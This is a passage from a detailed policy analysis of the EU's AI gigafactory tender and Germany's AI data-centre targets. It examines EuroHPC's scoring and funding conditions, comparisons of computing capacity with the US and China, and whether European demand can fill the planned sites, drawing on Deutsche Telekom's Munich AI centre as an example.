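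At that price, the consortium would have to install twice the minimum to receive the full €100 million. To receive the full €500 million over both phases, it would need equipment worth €2.9 billion, or about 37,000 chips. These would equal 250,000 H100s, more than three times the minimum, and draw about 92 MW, not counting anything else in the building. The sums EuroHPC offers therefore fit a site that uses its full 120 MW and are far too large for one that only meets the chip minimum. A higher price per chip would reduce the number of chips, but this conclusion holds unless chips become very expensive.

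A Lot 2 site needs equipment worth €5.9 billion to get the full €1 billion. That is more than the €4–5 billion EuroHPC estimates for a whole gigafactory, although this estimate is a lower limit and covers both lots.

### How EuroHPC ranks the bids

To qualify, the members of a bidding consortium need a combined average yearly turnover above €200 million. They also need recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 MW, less than a twentieth of the 120 MW that a Lot 1 site should eventually reach.

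EuroHPC then scores the quality of each bid. The technical plan counts for 40 per cent, the effect on European AI and sovereignty for 20 per cent, and the finances for 40 per cent. A bid needs at least 60 of 100 points under each heading and a minimum score on the individual items within that heading.

The quality score makes up half of the final result:

final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

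Scale and service count equally in the second term. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price and the others get proportionally fewer, so a bid that is 25 per cent more expensive gets 80.

The formula strongly rewards size. A Lot 1 bid with the minimum number of chips in both phases gets 10 of the 50 points for scale. A bid with 50,000 H100 equivalents in phase 1 and 100,000 in phase 2 gets all 50. That difference gives the larger bid 10 more points in the final score. It could charge 67 per cent more than the cheapest bid before losing that advantage. Chips above 100,000 H100 equivalents in Lot 1, or 200,000 in Lot 2, earn no extra points.

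Electricity counts for little by comparison. The quality of the power supply, including the grid connection, is worth up to 8 of the 100 technical points, or 1.6 points in the final score. The site itself, including land and permits, is worth the same. Both have a minimum of 5 out of 8, so a bid with a very poor grid connection fails. Among bids that pass that minimum, a better connection adds at most 0.6 points to the final score. A bidder that promises more chips can easily beat one whose site will be ready sooner, although EuroHPC also gives some points for a credible timetable.

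A high-scoring bid can still lose, because EuroHPC can't sign a contract unless the host state has firmly committed its share of the phase 1 money. If a state has money for only one site, its second-best bid loses even if it scores higher than the winners from other countries. Good bids that miss out go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the Governing Board can extend by up to another 12. If more EU money becomes available in that time, they are next in line for it.

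The rule prevents the EU from choosing a site that the host country won't pay for. It also means the seven winners may not be the seven best bids, and a poorer country with a good location may have no winning bid.

### The €10 billion

The amounts per site add up as follows.

| Public purchases, at most | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, four Lot 1 sites | €0.4 billion | €1.6 billion | €2 billion |
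| EU, three Lot 2 sites | €0.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €3 billion |
| EU, all seven sites | €1 billion | €4 billion | €5 billion |
| EU and member states | €2 billion | €8 billion | €10 billion |

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform also counts €20 billion of private investment, for a total of €30 billion. That is close to the €29.4 billion of equipment the seven sites would need for the EU to spend its full €5 billion under the 17 per cent limit. But buildings and running costs would be extra, so private investment would have to be well above €20 billion.

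Only the €1 billion in the first column is secure EU money. Member states have to match it, which would bring the total to €2 billion, a fifth of the headline sum. Open Future and Stan both pointed this out on the day the tender opened. Spread over five years and seven sites, the EU's €1 billion averages less than €30 million per site per year.

EuroHPC JU openly stated in its press release that most of the money would come from the next EU budget, and the tender documents are explicit about the conditions. But bidders have to plan as if the money were coming. EuroHPC tells them to assume the full €400 million or €800 million from the EU in phase 2, with at least the same amount from member states. It also rejects any bid without a credible and binding plan to reach full size.

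A bank assessing such a business plan will probably ignore the phase 2 income, or at least discount it heavily. For a Lot 1 site, that leaves at most €200 million in public purchases to support an investment that EuroHPC itself puts in the billions. The consortium can build in steps and doesn't need all the money at once. But if the public promise is meant to persuade investors, it has to do so with the secured part.

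### What the next EU budget has to settle

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets, called multiannual financial frameworks. The current one ends in December 2027 and the next runs from 2028 to 2034. All member states have to agree on it, and the European Parliament has to consent.

EuroHPC JU lists the conditions for spending the remaining €4 billion. The EU must adopt the new budget and its funding programmes. It then needs a financing decision and a work programme for the gigafactories, and enough money in the annual budgets. It must also set up a successor to EuroHPC, so a different organisation may sign the later contracts. Each consortium must have met its phase 1 obligations.

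The EU institutions were still negotiating the new budget when EuroHPC published the tender in July 2026. EuroHPC updated the tender page on 5 November and left these conditions unchanged. A late agreement would not be unusual, as the Council adopted the current budget in December 2020, two weeks before it took effect.

A short delay would do little harm, because the first sites are unlikely to open before 2028. If the money arrives in 2029, a consortium that uses its full 12 months would finish the expansion in 2030, just in time to count towards Germany's target. If it arrives in 2030 or later, the full-size site could easily be finished too late to count.

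A smaller budget would be more serious. The €4 billion has to compete with farming, defence, regional aid and other EU spending, and member states have to match it from their own budgets. If the EU provided only half, it could support fewer expansions or pay less for each. EuroHPC has not said which it would choose.

Consortia have to secure land and a grid connection for the full expansion to 120 or 150 MW, although phase 1 may use only 15 to 50 MW. If the EU doesn't fund phase 2, a consortium with plenty of private customers can still expand, but one without them will have a site about as powerful as JUPITER and a grid connection several times larger than it needs.

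## The argument that both plans are too small

Some critics think that even if the EU found all of its planned funding and Germany met both of its targets, the result would still be too small. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) make this case in the most detail in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*. Fox and Privitera work for the research group KIRA, and Schnitzer chaired the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government. Their study came out in September 2025, half a year before the German strategy, so they were criticising earlier plans, above all the plan for a single gigafactory with 100,000 chips.

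Critics who consider both plans too small argue that computing power limits both how good a country's own AI models can be and how widely its companies and authorities can use AI. Using AI also takes more computing power than it used to, because newer models give better answers when they spend more computing time on a question. A country with few AI chips has to rent computing power abroad, and foreign governments could attach conditions to that access or cut it off.

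Even if AI is getting cheaper, Fox and colleagues argue, a cheap model still needs a lot of chips once many people use it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and it put the cost of the final training run behind it at only $5.6 million. Yet DeepSeek reportedly had too few chips to offer its models as widely as it wanted. Fox and colleagues also say that the $5.6 million leaves out chips, electricity and salaries, though this is the weaker argument.

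### Germany's share of world AI computing

Fox and colleagues estimate that Germany has less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing. They rely on a database of AI supercomputers from the research institute Epoch AI, in which the United States had about three quarters of the recorded performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. The database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, so the estimate for Germany could be far from the true figure.

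A rough calculation suggests that "below 2 per cent" is a plausible figure for Germany's share. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its part of the server and network, so Borderstep's 500 MW of German AI and supercomputing capacity could run about 350,000 of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so Germany's share would be about 2 per cent. Some of the German capacity runs conventional supercomputers or older chips, which would lower that share.

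The study's ranking of future capacity is weaker evidence because it compares announcements, some of them from unofficial reports. With a 100,000-chip gigafactory, Germany would narrowly reach the second of four groups of countries, behind the United States, the United Arab Emirates, China, France, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. One planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have 20 million H100 equivalents by 2030, more than Stanford HAI counts in the whole world. If several such projects fail, Germany will rank higher.

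### The estimate of 4.2 GW

Fox and colleagues estimate that Germany will need 4.2 GW of AI computing by the end of 2028. They take Deloitte's figure of 1.6 GW for 2025 and let it grow by 27 per cent a year for four years:

1.6 GW × 1.27⁴ = 4.2 GW

The growth rate comes from the middle scenario of a model that McKinsey built for the British government. McKinsey keeps the model private, so outsiders can't check most of it, but Deloitte's own forecast for Germany implies a similar rate of 24.5 per cent. Neither McKinsey's model nor the 4.2 GW figure includes the training of leading general-purpose AI models.

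The study then describes three strategies, which differ in how much of this need Germany would meet at home.

| Strategy | What Germany would do by the end of 2028 | H100 equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ambition | meet 20 per cent of the need at home | 850,000 | 0.8 GW |
| Medium ambition | meet 80 per cent of it at home | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW |
| High ambition | also train and run its own leading models | 6 million | 5.9 GW |

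The German government's data centre strategy misreads this range as a forecast, stating that KIRA expects AI capacity to rise to between 0.8 and 5.9 GW. The figures are requirements, and the study leaves the government to choose between them. Fox and colleagues expected much less. If companies and research centres completed every project known at the time, Germany would reach at most 225,000 H100 equivalents within two to three years, about a quarter of what the low strategy requires.

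They would also spend far more public money. The low strategy assumes federal support for data centres and the wider AI industry in the low tens of billions of euros, and the high one in the low hundreds of billions. Under either strategy, they want at least 200,000 H100 equivalents in European-run centres by 2028.

The weak point in the 4.2 GW calculation is its starting figure of 1.6 GW. This is Deloitte's figure for AI-capable data centres, which Fox and colleagues treat as what Germany needed in 2025. By their own power formula, 1.6 GW would supply about a million H100s, more than four times as many as they think Germany could have after finishing every known project.

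Whether the German target is large enough depends on the baseline. Starting from Borderstep's 500 MW, the same growth rate gives 1.3 GW at the end of 2028 and 2.1 GW at the end of 2030, which is almost exactly the government's target. Starting from Deloitte's 1.6 GW, it gives 6.7 GW in 2030, and the target would cover less than a third of the need. Borderstep's figure is probably too low as a measure of need, because it covers only data centres in Germany and German companies also rent AI computing abroad. Deloitte's is probably too high. The real need is presumably in between, so the target would still be too low if Germany wanted to meet most of the need at home.

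The estimates also have smaller problems. Applying four years of growth is right only if the 1.6 GW figure is for the start of 2025. If it is for the end of that year, the need in 2028 is 3.3 GW. The high strategy's figure of 6 million H100 equivalents is only the midpoint of a range from 2.5 to 9.5 million. The bottom of that range is below the medium strategy's 3.4 million, although the high strategy is supposed to include everything in the medium one.

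The government set its target after the study appeared. If AI capacity grows steadily towards 2 GW in 2030, Germany will have about 1.15 GW at the end of 2028. That is more than the 0.8 GW in the study's low strategy but only about a third of the 3.4 GW in its medium one.

### The gap in power

The gap with the United States and China looks different depending on whether one measures electricity, computing performance or money.

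Electricity is the easiest measure to compare with the German targets. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of large AI sites from satellite images, permits and company documents. The largest site now running, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW, about two and a half times the power of all German AI and high-performance computing in 2025. The five largest American sites together have about 4,400 MW, more than German data centres of all kinds combined.

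The gap will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin as the largest planned site, with 2,263 MW by mid-2028. If Germany only just met the target, its entire AI capacity in 2030 would be smaller than that. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 might have 900 MW or 1,700 MW, either of which would be far more than any site in Germany has.

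China's sites look closer in size to those the EU is planning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a 170 MW Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, slightly more than the 150 MW that EuroHPC asks of a large gigafactory. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which argues for a much larger European build-out, puts China's share of the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, at about 11 per cent.

### The gap in computing performance

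Comparing data centres by megawatts overstates China's computing capacity. Horinger has 14 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5 per cent of its computing performance, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. Germany can buy American chips, so it should get more computing from each megawatt than China does.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing that manufacturers have delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

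The EU's seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents in total if four met the minimum for medium-scale sites and three met the minimum for large ones. That is 3.5 per cent of the world total given by Stanford HAI, and about 40 per cent of what Colossus 2 has today. Colossus 1, its predecessor, became the first site with 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then. A gigafactory that reaches the minimum size in 2029 would match the world's largest site of five years earlier.

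The Chinese figures are much less reliable than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) includes only verified Chinese systems, treats the result as a lower bound, and leaves China out of its chart of planned sites because there is too little information.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese AI computing. That implies a national total of about 2 million, but anything from 1.6 to 2.9 million fits the range. The evidence includes interviews, sales contracts and photographs that journalists collected, and Epoch AI warns that the same chips can appear in it twice, once when they are diverted and again when they are resold. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports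 from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Official Chinese figures don't help much. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) for 2025. But this is only a target, and it refers to 32-bit arithmetic, which makes up only 5 per cent of EuroHPC's score for an AI chip. China's share of about a tenth is therefore a reasonable estimate with a wide margin of error. Even the low end, 1.6 million H100 equivalents, is more than four times the 350,000 that Germany could run on 500 MW.

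### The gap in investment

The EU hopes for €30 billion of public and private money over several years. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that combined rate of up to $740 billion a year, the four companies would spend the equivalent of €30 billion (about $35 billion, assuming $1.15 to the euro) in roughly 17 days.

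This exaggerates the difference somewhat. The companies' totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of the money pays for data centres in Europe. But Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the order of magnitude is right.

A comparison with single sites may be easier to picture. The Colossus 2 figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and describe the site in June 2026, before its latest expansion.

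| | Power | H100 equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven EU gigafactories, complete | at least 930 MW | at least 600,000 | about €30 billion |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | $6.4 billion |

The whole EU programme is about as large as one American site was this summer. SpaceXAI brought that site to this size less than 16 months after it began clearing land, partly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

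The table also shows why China's investment is a poor guide to its computing power. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, while Colossus 2 cost about $32,000. With sites like these, China would have to spend well over twice as much as the United States to get the same performance.

Europe couldn't close the gap quickly even if it had the money. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint because new factories take years to build. European buyers would compete for scarce chips with companies that order far more of them.

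### How much power one gigafactory needs

The following is an original estimate, not a published figure, for a site with exactly 100,000 H100 equivalents. It assumes that every chip draws its rated maximum, which is 700 watts for an H100, 1,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 2,500 for AMD's MI455X. Like Fox and colleagues, it multiplies the power of the chips by 2.03 to cover the other computing hardware. It leaves out the 10 per cent they add for cooling and similar overheads, because IT connection power doesn't include those.

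power = 100,000 ÷ H100 equivalents per chip × watts per chip × 2.03

A B200 counts as 2.27 H100s on the scale that Fox and colleagues use, and an MI455X as 6.80 on EuroHPC's.

| Chip | Number of chips | IT power | Share of the 1,500 MW Germany wants to add | Share of Colossus 2's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 142 MW | 9 per cent | 11 per cent |
| B200 | about 44,000 | 89 MW | 6 per cent | 7 per cent |
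| MI455X | about 14,700 | 75 MW | 5 per cent | 6 per cent |

The B200 result is close to Epoch AI's finding for the Colossus 2 data centre, which uses B200 and B300 chips and needs about 85 MW for every 100,000 H100 equivalents. If a B200 is counted as 3.20 H100s, as on EuroHPC's scale, the result would fall to 63 MW. The multiplier of 2.03 is another rough assumption, and a different value would change all three results in proportion.

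Real gigafactories will probably be larger. The French AION consortium wants 200 MW, and Lockwood reports that the Spanish-Portuguese bid would start with 54 MW and could expand to 179 MW. A 200 MW site would still supply only 13 per cent of the AI capacity Germany wants to add. Germany would need about 17 gigafactories of the minimum size, with B200 chips, to reach its target, and the EU is offering seven for the whole continent. Winning one would help, but most of the growth has to come from ordinary private data centres.

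By the same estimate, if operators filled all 1,500 MW of Germany's target with B200 chips, they would add about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million now, and Epoch AI expects it to have 1.8 million early next year.

### Whether Europe needs to train the largest models

Defenders of smaller plans can reply that Europe mostly needs computing to use AI in factories, hospitals and public offices, and can leave training the largest models to others. Fox and colleagues accept part of the technical basis for this, since inference doesn't need the newest chips or the largest sites.

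Some evidence suggests that using AI matters more than training the very largest models. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. Chips are also improving faster at inference than their raw speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, worldwide capacity for running multi-step AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country that mainly wants to use AI may therefore get more from a new chip than its H100 equivalents indicate. But agents use far more computing than a chatbot answering a single question, so the need for computing could grow just as fast.

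This is a weak reply to the German estimates, because the 4.2 GW already excludes the training of leading models. Someone who thinks Germany should only use AI can reject the high strategy, but the medium one still requires 3.4 GW.

The reply weakens the case for the EU's plan more than Germany's, because the EU justifies gigafactories largely by the need to train very large models. Fox and colleagues expect that training a leading model at the end of 2028 will take 1.7 to 2.6 million H100 equivalents for 258 days. That is 70 to 110 times JUPITER's capacity, far above the Council's figure of three to four times. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100 equivalents would need 12 to 18 years to do the same training.

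That comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would start such a run. In 258 days, the same gigafactory could train a model with as much computing as the leading models used a little over two years earlier, if training runs grow 3.5- to 4-fold a year, as Fox and colleagues assume. They concede that this growth could slow considerably. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar figure for the largest future training runs, about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, but it also relies on extending current trends.

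A gigafactory would be more useful for training specialised models, such as those for industrial machinery. Fox and colleagues include this kind of training even in their low strategy, which suggests a gigafactory with 250,000 H100 equivalents. The EU's minimum for a large site is 100,000. The plan is therefore too small for this purpose by a factor of two or three, but a consortium with enough customers could close the gap by expanding.

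### Whether American spending is the right test

American companies build data centres for customers around the world, including in Germany. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Similarly, Germany makes far more cars than it needs because it exports them, and Denmark does not need to match its output. If German companies can rent American computing on good terms, a large investment gap with the United States does them little harm.

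The EU's plan is also quite big compared with what the EU already has. Stan reports that the seven gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

It might be fairer to compare Germany's share of AI computing with its share of the world economy. Fox and colleagues note that Germany produces about 4.2 per cent of the world's economic output, so a share of AI computing below 2 per cent is less than half of what one would expect. This gap is much smaller than the one with the United States, but it is hard to close because the world total is growing so fast. They extrapolate that total to 225 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028. Germany would need 9.5 million to have 4.2 per cent of it, far more than even their high strategy provides.

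Germany would have 1.15 GW in 2028 if it were on track to meet its target. If all of that ran B200 chips, it could supply about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, or 0.6 per cent of the projected world total. The projection may be too high, especially if chip factories can't keep up. But for Germany to hold even 2 per cent, world capacity would have to stay below 65 million H100 equivalents, which is less than four times what Stanford HAI already counts. So Germany's share will probably fall even if the government meets its target.

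Whether the plans are too small depends on why Germany wants the computing. Europe 2031 argues that a continent with a large share of the world's computing has leverage, because other countries will hesitate to restrict its access to AI. Both plans are clearly too small to give Europe that leverage. But a machine builder that wants to run AI in its factories needs enough computing at an affordable price, whatever the world total is. For such users, the case for a larger target depends on how much computing they will buy.

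## The argument that customers must come first

A second group of critics doubts that European users will buy enough computing to fill the planned sites. The operator of an idle gigafactory still has to pay for the building, staff and loans, and the chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask whether the sites will be "cathedrals in the desert", an Italian expression for grand public projects in places that have no use for them.

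This worry is compatible with the complaint that the plans are too small, because Germany could have far fewer chips than its economy would ideally use and still have more than its companies will pay for in 2029.

### The study by interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung

*Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) examines how the owners of very large AI sites find customers. Hess works for the think tank interface and Sieker for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They argue that the European Commission treats a shortage of computing power as the main reason Europe trails in AI, and therefore plans supply without asking who will use it.

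They started with the AI models that needed the most computing to train. By October 2025 they counted 36 models above a common threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. American developers had trained 28 of these, Asian developers six and the French company Mistral two. They then collected public information on existing and planned sites with more than 30,000 AI chips in the United States and Europe, and sorted the sites by user. Some AI developers, such as Google and xAI, build their own sites. Others rent most or all of a site that another company builds, as OpenAI does with Microsoft and Oracle. At the remaining sites, many customers rent chips at the same time.

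The method shows how other companies fill their sites but doesn't measure how much computing European firms would buy, which Hess and Sieker admit is difficult to assess. Many of the projects on their list have only been announced, often without a stated number of chips.

Hess and Sieker draw two scenarios from this. In the first, a gigafactory has one or a few anchor customers that train and run leading AI models. This fits the EU's original goal, but Europe has only one such developer, Mistral, and it already has its own plans. In the second, the site serves many companies, start-ups and researchers with smaller jobs. They consider this more realistic for Europe, but the gigafactory would then probably no longer serve the EU's original purpose. It would compete for users with the AI factories and for business with neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

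A rough calculation shows how different the two scenarios are for a sales team. The smallest permitted gigafactory needs about 11,000 of AMD's MI455X chips, and 70 per cent utilisation means keeping 7,700 of them busy. Hess and Sieker define a small to moderate job as one that takes up to a few dozen chips for somewhere between a few hours and a few days. A customer that uses 20 chips for three days every month occupies two chips on average, so the site would need about 3,850 such customers. One AI developer that uses 2,000 chips all year round would replace a thousand of them. (Companies that run a finished model day and night would be somewhere in between.)

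Even large training jobs don't fill a site for long. Hess and Sieker cite an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on more than 20,000 older chips for about three months. A site with 100,000 H100s could do the same work in four days, after which it would need another job.

They recommend that bidders state their expected workloads and name users who have committed. They also want goals that fit Europe's existing AI industry, and services that distinguish a gigafactory from hyperscalers and neoclouds, such as ready-made software and help for new users.

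### How much of this advice is in the tender

In slides from March 2026, four months before the tender opened, Hess (2026) quoted the EU's new legal definition of a gigafactory and added "no agreement on the purpose!" The definition covers everything from developing very large models to running them for many users. EuroHPC kept this definition in the tender, so the objection still applies. Another paper by interface, on AI and energy, also warns that Europe is paying too little attention to demand.

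A broad purpose lets an operator sell whatever customers want. But it makes the site harder to design, because a company with a 20-chip job has no reason to pay for the fast connections that a very large training run needs.

EuroHPC did follow some of the advice. It asks for finished AI services as well as bare machines, and independent financial experts will examine each business plan. It also lets a consortium start with a few large customers, as in the first scenario, if it has a plan with dates for reaching a wider group, as in the second.

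Evidence of demand has little weight in the scoring, though. The closest criterion, on the business model and market strategy, is worth up to 5 of the 100 points in the final score. A bid needs 3 of those to pass, so an excellent sales plan gains at most 2 points over a barely adequate one. A bid gains 10 points by going from the minimum number of chips to the maximum that counts. EuroHPC JU also requires experience in selling AI computing to a range of customers, but revenue of €5 million over three years is enough, while a full-size site would need hundreds of millions every year.

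### Deutsche Telekom's objections

Deutsche Telekom, which is considering a gigafactory in Bavaria, has similar doubts about the tender. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, called it somewhat disappointing at a press conference on 9 November 2026, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. Höttges said the plan had originally provided for 30 to 35 per cent utilisation, but this referred only to the computing part, which left 10 to 15 per cent at most. Operators would also have to reserve 60 per cent of their capacity for the public sector, he said, and the idle machines would be expensive. Telekom's investors could not finance this at present, he said.

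The 30 to 35 per cent probably comes from the limit on public payments. The EU and member states together can pay at most 34 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. The offer sounded more generous in 2025, when Hess and Sieker described a fund that would cover about a third of each site's entire capital cost. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU also told member states that public buyers would receive a percentage of a site's total computing capacity for five years. The 34 per cent limit doesn't guarantee any level of utilisation, but a bidder could easily have concluded that a third of the money would buy a third of the capacity.

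Höttges's figure of 10 to 15 per cent is plausible once a site's other costs are included. If all costs over five years are 2.3 to 3.4 times the equipment cost, then 34 per cent of the equipment cost is 10 to 15 per cent of the total.

The prices in the tender lead to a similar result. In an example of how it will score bids, EuroHPC JU uses €2.50 for an hour on one chip with development tools and €3.50 with finished AI services. Suppose these were the prices for one H100 equivalent, and that a site had the minimum number of them. In Lot 1, where the average price would be €3, the maximum public purchases of €1 billion over five years would pay for:

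€1 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ €3 ÷ 8,760 hours = about 7,600 chips, or 10 per cent of 75,000

The table gives the same calculation for both lots, with an average price of €2.90 in Lot 2.

| Share of capacity that public buyers would fill | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 6 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Both phases, with the maximum purchases | 10 per cent | 16 per cent |

EuroHPC made up these prices to illustrate the scoring, so the close match with Höttges's figure is partly luck. Still, his figure looks about right for the share of capacity that public buyers would fill, though on the high side for phase 1, the only phase with secured EU money. Utilisation of the whole site could be higher, because the consortium can sell the remaining capacity to other customers.

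The 60 per cent is much harder to explain. In the tender specifications, 60 per cent is the share of the *purchased* time in Lot 2 that goes to managed machines and development tools, not the share of the site an operator must keep free. A reserve of 60 per cent would also be oddly large for purchases of 10 or 15 per cent. Höttges may have meant a service guarantee in the model contract, or the best-efforts clause on very large training jobs. An operator who wanted to be ready for such a job at any time would leave many chips idle, but the clause doesn't require that. Bernhard doesn't report which rule Höttges meant.

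This is the most important of the three numbers. If operators really had to reserve 60 per cent of capacity and public buyers paid for only 15 per cent, private customers could fill at most the other 40 per cent, so paid utilisation could not exceed 55 per cent. Without the reserve, it could in theory approach 100 per cent.

Before Höttges spoke, EuroHPC JU had already described the gigafactories in its tender as mainly industrial projects in which public authorities have a limited role as an anchor customer. It wants sites that can eventually do without operating subsidies. On 5 November, it gave Lot 1 bidders more time but did not change the content of the call documents. By this reasoning, a consortium that needs the public sector to fill a third of its site has the wrong business plan. This position is consistent, but it weakens the EU's own argument that public purchases make these sites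 much less risky for investors.

Telekom has an interest in better terms, and the tender was still open when Höttges complained about it. He also said that Germany absolutely needs a gigafactory but Telekom doesn't, and that the company wants to build one only if it can make money from it.

Bidders could also have argued that the public purchases of computing time might add less to total demand than their size suggests. Some of the time will go free of charge to start-ups and small companies that might otherwise have paid for it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides, also describes a right for the public buyers to resell their time. If they used it, the operator's anchor customer would also be its competitor.

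### What an idle chip costs

This example uses made-up but plausible costs for one MI455X chip. As in the earlier estimate, the chip and its share of the other equipment cost €80,000 and last five years, or €16,000 a year. The building, staff, maintenance and interest cost another €12,000 a year. The operator has to pay this €28,000 even if nobody uses the chip. Electricity costs €0.60 for every hour of use (about 5 kilowatts at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour), and the example ignores the power an idle chip draws.

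cost per chip-hour = €28,000 ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + €0.60

The last column assumes that customers pay €7 an hour.

| Utilisation | Paid hours per year | Cost per chip-hour | Result per chip and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 1,314 | €21.90 | loss of €19,600 |
| 35 per cent | 3,066 | €9.70 | loss of €8,400 |
| 70 per cent | 6,132 | €5.20 | profit of €11,200 |

An hour of computing costs more than four times as much to provide at 15 per cent utilisation as at 70 per cent. No customer would pay the difference, because a competitor with higher utilisation could charge far less.

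At €7 an hour, the site breaks even at 50 per cent utilisation. If public buyers fill 35 per cent of capacity, the operator has to sell only another 15 per cent to private customers. If public buyers fill 15 per cent, the operator has to sell another 35 per cent, more than twice as much. Höttges's disappointment is therefore understandable, even though nobody expects a gigafactory to have only public customers.

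The price of computing may also fall as better chips appear. If it drops by a fifth, to €5.60, the site needs 64 per cent utilisation to break even. It could never reach that if it had to keep 60 per cent of its capacity for public buyers who paid for only 15. So if Höttges is right about the reserve, he is probably right about the investors too. Otherwise, the project is risky but could be quite profitable.

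These results depend heavily on the assumed price and costs. The general pattern doesn't, as long as most of the costs are fixed.

### Telekom's AI centre in Munich

While Telekom complains about the tender, it is expanding its own AI centre in Munich because customers want more capacity. The centre, called the Industrial AI Cloud, opened in February 2026 after an investment of about €1 billion. In early September, it was running at more than 60 per cent of capacity, according to *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), an item on a German investor news site. Two months later, Telekom board member Ferri Abolhassan said it was sold out.

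LKZ's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026) reports that the centre was full shortly after it opened, which is hard to reconcile with the September figure. Perhaps one report is based on signed contracts and the other on chips in use. If "sold out" refers to contracts, some chips may still be idle for part of the day.

Telekom is now doubling the number of high-performance chips and raising the centre's power to 20 MW, for just under €250 million. That is a quarter of the cost of the first stage, presumably because the building and much of the infrastructure are already there. Telekom is also planning a third stage.

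The users Bernhard lists are mostly industrial, including Siemens, Daimler Truck, the chemical park operator Currenta and the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots. PhysicsX, which makes engineering software, and Noxtua, which develops AI for lawyers, are also customers, and the German language model Soofi is being trained there. None is an AI developer on the scale of OpenAI, so Munich is a real example of the second scenario in the interface study.

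It is also closer in size to the start of a gigafactory than one might think. EuroHPC's guide for phase 1 of a Lot 1 site is 15 to 30 MW, and Munich will have 20. The centre is therefore good evidence that a phase 1 site in Germany could find customers, at least with an experienced sales team and the right chips. (According to Abolhassan, customers mainly want Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the centre's other type of card is harder to sell.)

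Munich is much weaker evidence of demand for phase 2. A 120 MW site would be six times as large as the expanded centre, and a 150 MW site seven and a half times as large. Either would need customers beyond those Munich already has. The first customers are probably the easiest to win, since companies like Siemens have their own AI specialists and know what they want to compute. Abolhassan said that smaller industrial firms need a lot of advice before they can build an AI application, so each will take more work to win and may buy less.

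He also said Telekom had enough interested customers to fill six or seven more floors. This would bring demand much closer to the size of a gigafactory, depending on how much fits on a floor. But interested companies haven't signed anything, and some will drop out when they see the price or get a better offer.

Faster computing doesn't always increase the computing hours customers pay for either. Daimler Truck can now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. If it uses seven times as many chips for a seventh of the time, the operator sells the same number of chip-hours as before. Demand then grows only if the faster testing leads Daimler Truck to run more tests, which is plausible but not certain.

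Abolhassan's remarks also contradict part of the German government's case. He said a company can get money, land and even power, but everyone who offers them asks whether it can find enough customers. Höttges agreed that neither the location nor the power supply was the limiting factor for a gigafactory. That may be truer for Telekom, a large company with good access to sites, than for others.

### Where European AI developers get their computing

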